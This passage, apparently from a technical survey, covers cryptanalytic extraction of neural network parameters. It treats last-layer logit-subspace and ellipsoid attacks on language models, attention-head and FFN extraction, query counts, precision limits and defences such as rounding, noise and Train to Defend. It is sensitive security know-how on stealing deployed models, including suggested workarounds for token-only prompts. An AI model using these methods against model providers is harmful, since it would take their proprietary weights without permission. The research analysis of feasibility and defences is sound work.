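They tested the method on Pythia-14M, a very small language model, with γ merged into U and ε treated as negligible. They didn't use it on OpenAI's models because fitting the ellipsoid takes time proportional to d⁶, which means doubling the width d makes it 64 times slower.

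Recognising which normalisation a model uses is much easier. The attacker subtracts the average logit vector from all the others, which cancels LayerNorm's offset. The resulting vectors span one dimension fewer than the model's width if the model uses LayerNorm, and the full width if it uses RMSNorm. Carlini and colleagues found the missing dimension in GPT-2 and Pythia but not in LLaMA, as expected. OpenAI's Ada and Babbage also had it. Gopher-7B, a Google DeepMind model that combines RMSNorm with biases, did not, so biases alone don't make an RMSNorm model look like it uses LayerNorm. The researchers couldn't test GPT-3.5-turbo because they had already deleted its data.

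### The price of the ellipsoid

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* estimates the cost of recovering the ellipsoid through a commercial interface. An ellipsoid in d dimensions that need not be centred at zero has d(d + 3)/2 coefficients, so the attacker needs about that many outputs. For a width of 4,096, that is about 8.4 million outputs, whereas slightly more than 4,096 are enough to recover U up to G. If the interface returns only a few log-probabilities at a time, each output takes a number of queries proportional to d. The estimates below use OpenAI's prices from September 2025.

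| Model | Width | Outputs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper estimate) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million at GPT-4-turbo prices |

Carlini and colleagues estimated that recovering Babbage-002's matrix up to G would cost $12. Spending roughly $1,000 more would remove about 1.2 million of the 2.4 million unknown numbers in G.

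Computing time is a bigger obstacle than money. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta timed an ellipsoid-fitting method in 8 to 256 dimensions on 64 processor cores. From those times, they extrapolated that a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years, though they offer this only as a rough guide. For large models, the method also needs too much memory to run on graphics processors, and the approximations they tried made the results far worse.

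On a language model with a million parameters and a width of 64, they did recover the ellipsoid accurately. The constant ε puts outputs slightly inside the ellipsoid instead of on it. This had caused some failures with the earlier fitting method, which could return a surface that wasn't an ellipsoid. A method that fits only ellipsoids solved this, although it slightly underestimated the ellipsoid's size. In larger models the outputs lie closer to the surface, so ε should matter less.

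### A signature that is hard to copy

Because the ellipsoid is hard to recover, *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* proposes using it to prove which model produced an output. Someone who knows the last layer can check whether a single vector of log-probabilities lies on the model's ellipsoid, without seeing the prompt or the rest of the weights. In a test with Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-oss, the outputs lay several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipsoid of the model that produced them than to those of the other models. The check also distinguished Olmo 2 from the checkpoint just before it.

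The linear subspace of the logits also identifies a model, but anyone who has recovered the subspace can generate new vectors in it. No known method produces new points on an ellipsoid without fitting it first. This protection is far weaker than a cryptographic signature, since the work of fitting grows only as a power of the width and a faster method may exist. A forger could also collect genuine outputs and combine them into a text the model never wrote. Checking a signature requires log-probabilities, which few providers return.

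### Below the last layer

Once the attacker has the ellipsoid, they know the final hidden vectors up to one common rotation. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) asks what the attacker can learn from these vectors about the layer underneath. The note presents no new attack. In a toy model of width 64, Khilar recovers U up to a rotation with an error of 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ when the logits are exact. Noise barely affects the estimate of the width, but the error in U grows in proportion to the noise, reaching about 0.036 when the noise is as large as the logits.

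Khilar then puts an FFN with 32 hidden neurons and a residual path before the final normalisation, and feeds it inputs from an 8-dimensional subspace. The resulting hidden vectors span 40 dimensions, so the usual attack gives a width of 40. But the vectors lie on a curved surface with only about 8 dimensions, and measuring that lower dimension reveals a nonlinear layer. Queries cannot recover 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in the layer's matrix W₁, because those weights act only on directions the inputs never use, so changing them affects no output.

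Khilar concludes that attacks stop at the last layer because information is missing, not because nobody has found the right technique. The toy model is weak evidence for this. Most of the weights that stay hidden do so because the inputs fill only 8 of 64 dimensions, and a real model's inputs may fill many more. The analysis also uses only the set of possible hidden vectors, whereas an attacker knows which prompt produced which vector.

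The final normalisation hides the length of the residual stream from an attacker working backwards. In principle, ε leaks this length, because it makes an output fall short of the ellipsoid by an amount that depends on how long the stream was. If s is 1 and ε is 10⁻⁵, the squared length of the normalised vector is about one part in 100,000 too small. If s is 10, the shortfall is one part in ten million, which is close to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. To detect the shortfall, the attacker would first need to know the ellipsoid to at least that accuracy.

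## From one isolated layer to a whole deployed model

In principle, an attacker could work out a whole transformer's function without isolating any of its layers. Sarangi and colleagues proved that a network's outputs on 2q + 1 generic inputs determine its function if the network is analytic and has q parameters. The theorem also covers transformers whose operations are all analytic. For a model with 7 billion parameters, about 14 billion outputs would single out its function among all those the architecture can compute. No finite set of inputs does this for every ReLU network.

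The result resembles the fact that n + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree n. But there is a formula for computing a polynomial's coefficients from the points, and neural networks in general have no such formula for their parameters. The attacker would have to solve billions of nonlinear equations at once, and training a copy to match the model's outputs can end in a poor local solution.

The theorem also assumes exact answers. Take a network with a single parameter θ:

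f(x) = sin(θx)

Its outputs at x = 1, √2 and √3 determine θ exactly. But at those inputs, the outputs for θ = 1 and θ = 1 + 82π (about 258.6) differ by less than 0.023, although the second function oscillates more than 250 times as fast. An attacker who sees outputs to only one decimal place can't rely on these three to tell the two functions apart.

Sarangi and colleagues also study stacks of attention layers but leave out FFNs and LayerNorm to keep the mathematics manageable. If the attacker can read the output of every layer for every token, d(2H + 1) + 1 suitably chosen inputs are enough for almost every stack of width d with at most H heads per layer, however many layers it has. For a width of 4,096 and 32 heads per layer, that is 266,241 inputs.

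They also give a procedure that recovers one head from only d + 1 inputs. As in the attack by Bhattamishra and colleagues, one-token inputs reveal the value map. One longer input then reveals the attention weights, and the logarithms of their ratios give the score matrix. The procedure requires the layer's full output, which a deployed language model doesn't return for its inner layers.

### Layers that the attacker can't reach directly

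The attacks on attention recover one layer from its raw output, but in a complete model the attacker sees that output only after it has passed through every later layer. This has little effect on attacks against ReLU networks, because the later layers are linear near almost every input and only rescale the change in slope at a kink. In a transformer, the later layers apply an unknown nonlinear function. Kim and Kim's method separates the heads by fitting a fraction to the outputs for different numbers of copies of a token, and the outputs no longer have that form after passing through the later layers.

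Even an attacker who had recovered the first layer could only compute the inputs to the second layer, not set them directly. The multi-head attack needs an altered token followed by identical copies of another token, but a language model's first layer produces different outputs for identical copies.

For example, take three tokens of width one with the values 4, 1 and 1, and a head that returns the plain average of the tokens each position attends to. With residual addition, the first token becomes 4 + 4 = 8. The second attends to 4 and 1, so it becomes 1 + 2.5 = 3.5. The third attends to all three and becomes 1 + 2 = 3. The two tokens that started as 1 therefore reach the second layer with different values. An attacker who knew the first layer exactly could search for inputs whose tokens are identical after that layer, but the published attacks on attention don't include this step.

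Errors could also compound from layer to layer. In Kim and Kim's experiments, errors typically grew by a factor of about 7 million even for two heads of width three. If recovering each further layer multiplied the error by the same factor, an error of 10⁻¹⁶ would reach 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ after one layer and 0.005 after two, making the third layer unrecoverable. This is only an illustration, because the factor varies widely between models.

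### Prompts made of tokens

Kim and Kim's attack sends q + tu, a vector q moved by a chosen amount t in a chosen direction u. An attacker typing a prompt can send only tokens from the model's vocabulary, and doesn't know which vectors the model assigns to them. The attacker therefore can't take the small steps used to measure curvature, negate inputs to remove the FFN, or scale down a probe vector to keep the attention weights from saturating.

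An isolated attention layer might still reveal a lot about its parameters even if an attacker can use only tokens. The workarounds below without a citation follow from the formulas for attention and have no experimental support.

Consider one head without position encoding. Suppose token a alone returns 3, token b alone returns 1, and a followed by b returns 2.2. The weight on a must then be 0.6, so its exponential is 1.5 times that of b. The attacker can now predict the answer to a, a, b without knowing either embedding:

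(1.5·3 + 1.5·3 + 1·1) / (1.5 + 1.5 + 1) = 2.5

A table of such score differences for all pairs of tokens, together with the one-token answers, determines the head's output for every prompt. With 32,000 tokens the table has about a billion entries, but the attacker would have to measure fewer because the score matrix has low rank. The attacker still couldn't determine the embeddings and the score matrix separately, since a change of basis in one can cancel a change in the other.

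An attacker can still separate several heads by sending a followed by copies of b, because this step works for any two vectors. Kim and Kim add probe vectors to match the heads across queries, but the vocabulary is unlikely to contain a token for the sum. The attacker could compare values instead. In each head, the difference in value between tokens a and c equals the difference between a and b plus the difference between b and c. If two heads have differences of 1 and 4 between a and b, 2 and 7 between b and c, and 3 and 11 between a and c, then 1 belongs with 2 and 4 with 7. The other matching would give 8 and 6. This method fails if the heads have the same value vector.

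When applied to a deployed model, these ideas have the same problem with depth as the published attacks. A chat service also usually places its own tokens around the customer's text, so the attacker doesn't control the whole sequence or choose its last token.

### Positions break the repeated-token method

Kim and Kim's model has no position encoding, so m copies of a token have equal scores and contribute m equal terms to the softmax. Position encodings can give each copy a different score.

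Suppose one head has r = 2, so the altered token's exponential is twice that of a copy, and c = 1, the difference in their values. Without a position encoding, the answers for one, two and three copies are 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5, after subtracting the answer for a single copy. Now suppose the position encoding halves a token's exponential with each place further from the end.

| Copies | Exponential of the altered token | Sum for the copies | Answer |
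|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 + 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 | 1/8 |

An attacker who fits the formula without positions to the first two answers gets r = 0, which no finite score can produce. The fitted formula also predicts 1/6 for three copies instead of 1/8.

Rotary encodings (RoPE) also make the score depend on the distance between tokens, though in a more complicated way. The attack on a single head is easier to repair, because it uses only two tokens at fixed positions. The last token's score with itself no longer cancels, so each column of the score matrix has one extra unknown, which one extra probe per column can find. The repaired attack needs d² + 2d queries instead of d² + d, and it recovers the score matrix only for neighbouring tokens. Recovering it for other distances requires further queries or knowledge of how the encoding works.

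### Feed-forward layers wider than their input

A transformer's FFN is usually expansive, meaning it has a layer wider than the one before it. Zhang and colleagues report that most cryptanalytic attacks don't extend to expansive networks because the equations don't have enough rank to determine the weights.

For example, suppose a network has one input, x, and two hidden neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(x + 1). A neuron in the next layer multiplies their outputs by weights a and b and adds the results. At x = 1, both hidden neurons are active and change by the same amount when x changes, so the attacker can measure only a + b. At x = −0.5, only the second is active, so the attacker can measure b. The attacker must combine the two measurements to recover both weights.

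Zhang and colleagues treat recovery from one point and recovery from several points as separate cases, and in the second they combine projected measurements to reduce the problem. They tested eight expansive networks with various activation functions, but relied on the wraparound arithmetic described earlier to fully recover those with smooth, unbounded activations.

Rank is therefore less of a barrier than depth. Shi and Fu's attack on gated FFNs already worked with three times as many hidden units as inputs, and attackers have extracted expansive ReLU networks end to end. All these attacks still need suitable inputs to the wide layer.

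### The number of queries at production size

Take one attention layer of width 4,096 with 32 heads, about the size found in a small modern language model. Kim and Kim's formula gives

4·32·4,096² − 2·32 + 1 = 2,147,483,585

queries. At a thousand queries per second, this would take 25 days. The queries contain up to 65 tokens each and about 72 billion in total.

If each head has dimension 128, the layer stores only about 67 million weights. The attack makes about 32 queries for each of them because it does not exploit the low rank of the score matrices.

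Kim and Kim's low-rank version uses this structure and needs 8HL − 6H + 1 queries, where L is the number of random measurements. Their theorem requires L to be at least 2Crd, where r is the rank and C is a constant of unknown size. The attack would need 268 million queries if C were 1, and about as many as the ordinary version or more if C were at least 8.

A determined attacker with direct access to the layer could make this many queries, but achieving the required precision would be harder. With a gap of 0.1 between the heads' r values, the factor in Kim and Kim's conservative error bound rises from 1.3 billion for eight heads to about 2 × 10⁴⁰ for 32.

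### The precision of a real model

Language models usually compute in 16-bit formats such as bfloat16, which keeps eight significant binary digits, while a 64-bit floating-point number keeps 53. For numbers between 1 and 2, rounding to bfloat16 causes an error of up to 0.004, about 35 trillion times the largest rounding error in 64-bit arithmetic. A service can return outputs with more digits, but those outputs still contain the errors from the model's internal calculations.

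The single-head attack can still work in a small example when outputs are rounded to bfloat16. The head with value vector (1, 2) returned 1.6225 for the query that reveals W₁₁ = 0.5. Rounding changes this to 1.625, and the attacker infers W₁₁ = 0.511.

Two heads are much harder to extract than one. In the earlier example, r is 2 for one head and 3 for the other. If the copied token alone returns 0, the outputs for one to four copies are 1.4167, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7619.

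| How the oracle rounds | Recovered r values |
|---|---|
| No rounding | 2 and 3 |
| Four decimal places | 1.90 and 2.90 |
| bfloat16 | 2.51 and −2.62 |

A negative r is impossible because r is an exponential. The attacker would need to choose better probes or combine many more answers. The fit is this sensitive even though the two heads are easy to tell apart when the answers are exact.

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), a study of extraction through power measurements, rules out the polynomial-time ReLU attacks for its targets, 16-bit convolutional networks. It argues that those attacks rely on high precision, typically 64-bit, and on relatively small or simple networks that don't widen. The attack on the last layer of OpenAI's models worked despite limited precision because it combines thousands of answers.

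Commercial interfaces return even less than the laboratory oracles. Few still provide log-probabilities, and a service that returns only text gives the attacker no numerical output. Even a high-precision log-probability is a poor substitute for a layer's raw output, because it depends on the whole model.

### Rounding and noise as defences

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues wrote that any of three defences would easily break their ReLU attack as presented: detecting the attack, adding noise to the computation, or returning only the label. Later attacks overcame the label-only defence for some networks, and attackers have also overcome moderate rounding and noise.

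Hasan and Vassilev tested rounding and noise separately on the FFN of one of their small vision transformers, either rounding every output to four decimal places or adding random noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁴. With the usual step size of 0.01, the average cosine between recovered and true directions fell from 0.92 to about 0.33, which is roughly the value expected for random directions at this width.

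To estimate curvature, the attacker divides by the square of the step size, h. Rounding to four decimals can change each answer by up to 5 × 10⁻⁵, which can change an off-diagonal entry of the Hessian by up to 5 × 10⁻⁵/h². This is 0.5 for h = 0.01 but only 0.0006 for h = 0.3. Longer steps make the curvature approximation less exact, but GELU bends gradually enough that the attacker can use somewhat longer steps.

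| Step size | Average cosine with rounding | Average cosine with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3255 | 0.3295 |
| 0.05 | 0.3875 | 0.3348 |
| 0.10 | 0.6901 | 0.4034 |
| 0.20 | 0.9135 | 0.7513 |
| 0.30 | 0.9188 | 0.9081 |

An attacker doesn't know the true directions, but can choose the step at which the recovered directions best reproduce the measured Hessians. In both tests, that step was 0.30. Trying all five steps would take 40,965 queries instead of 8,193.

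The test covers one GELU model and one setting for each defence. Coarser rounding might work. Rounding to two decimals would require a step about ten times longer to keep the rounding error equally small, and a step of 3 would probably reach well beyond the region where GELU curves. Coarser rounding would also distort the outputs more, and Hasan and Vassilev didn't measure how their defences affected legitimate users.

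An attacker can respond to rounded outputs in a similar way when the network uses ReLU. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by Noman and colleagues that measures slopes over longer intervals. If outputs are rounded to four decimals, a slope measured over a distance of 0.001 can be wrong by up to 0.1, but one measured over a distance of 1 can be wrong by at most 0.0001. A longer interval doesn't make the slope less accurate as long as it contains no kink, because the function is exactly linear there.

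### Training a network to resist extraction

Kurian and Aysu presented Train to Defend in 2025 as the first defence designed specifically against cryptanalytic extraction. It changes how the owner trains the network, so it requires no extra computation when the network is in use. For selected pairs of neurons i and j in a layer, it adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · Σ ‖w_i − w_j‖²

where w_i and w_j are the neurons' incoming weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that neurons with similar weights will switch at the same time, so the attacker measures a mixture of their jumps. Protecting the first layer is enough if the attack has to recover the layers in order. Kurian and Aysu reported that existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours.

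Wu and colleagues found that neurons with similar weights need not switch together. Two neurons with inputs x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 and x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.1 have identical weights, but along the line x₂ = 0 they switch at x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 1.1. An attacker who takes steps of 0.01 crosses one kink at a time and can measure each jump separately.

The defence had worked mainly because the existing attack mixed up measurements from different neurons, which spoiled the recovered weights. The attack assigned two measurements to the same neuron if enough of their weight ratios agreed, even if the rest were very different. With a threshold of three matching entries, for instance, it would merge neurons with weights (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 3, 9).

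Wu and colleagues' replacement, SimBreak, finds the single scale that best fits all the entries of the two vectors. In this example, even the best scale leaves a mismatch of 35%, so SimBreak treats the neurons as distinct. It also checks whether the biases agree at the same scale, which separates neurons whose weights are almost parallel.

In tests on six protected ReLU networks trained on MNIST, SimBreak raised the proportion of first-layer neurons whose weights and biases the attack recovered, up to scale and sign, from 0% to 100%. The largest relative error was about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The tests covered only the protected layer and didn't include finding the neurons' signs or extracting the rest of the network.

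None of the six networks was a transformer. Of the defence tests described here, only Hasan and Vassilev's involved transformers, and in those tests the attacker had direct access to one FFN.

A similar penalty might protect attention better than it protects ReLU layers. If the owner trained the heads of a layer to have nearly equal score matrices, the heads' poles would be closer together and the attacker would need more precise answers to separate them. But an attacker who only wants a working copy could replace nearly equal heads with one head. Making the heads similar might also reduce the model's accuracy.

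### Keeping the architecture secret

The attacks on transformer layers assume that the attacker knows the architecture, so a provider might hope that keeping it secret offers some protection.

Keeping the architecture secret offers little protection for fully connected ReLU networks. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, recover the number of layers and their widths during the extraction. The attacker guesses a layer's width and increases the guess until the results show it is right. If the guess is two neurons too large, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in two zeros. In another test, which the attack already uses to find a neuron's sign, two outputs are equal only when the width is right. Shen and colleagues extracted networks end to end this way, including some with layers wider than their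 input.

Both signals come from recovering ReLU layers in order, so they don't carry over directly to a transformer. But the last-layer attack reveals a transformer's width, and Kim and Kim's method can find the number of distinguishable heads in an isolated layer.
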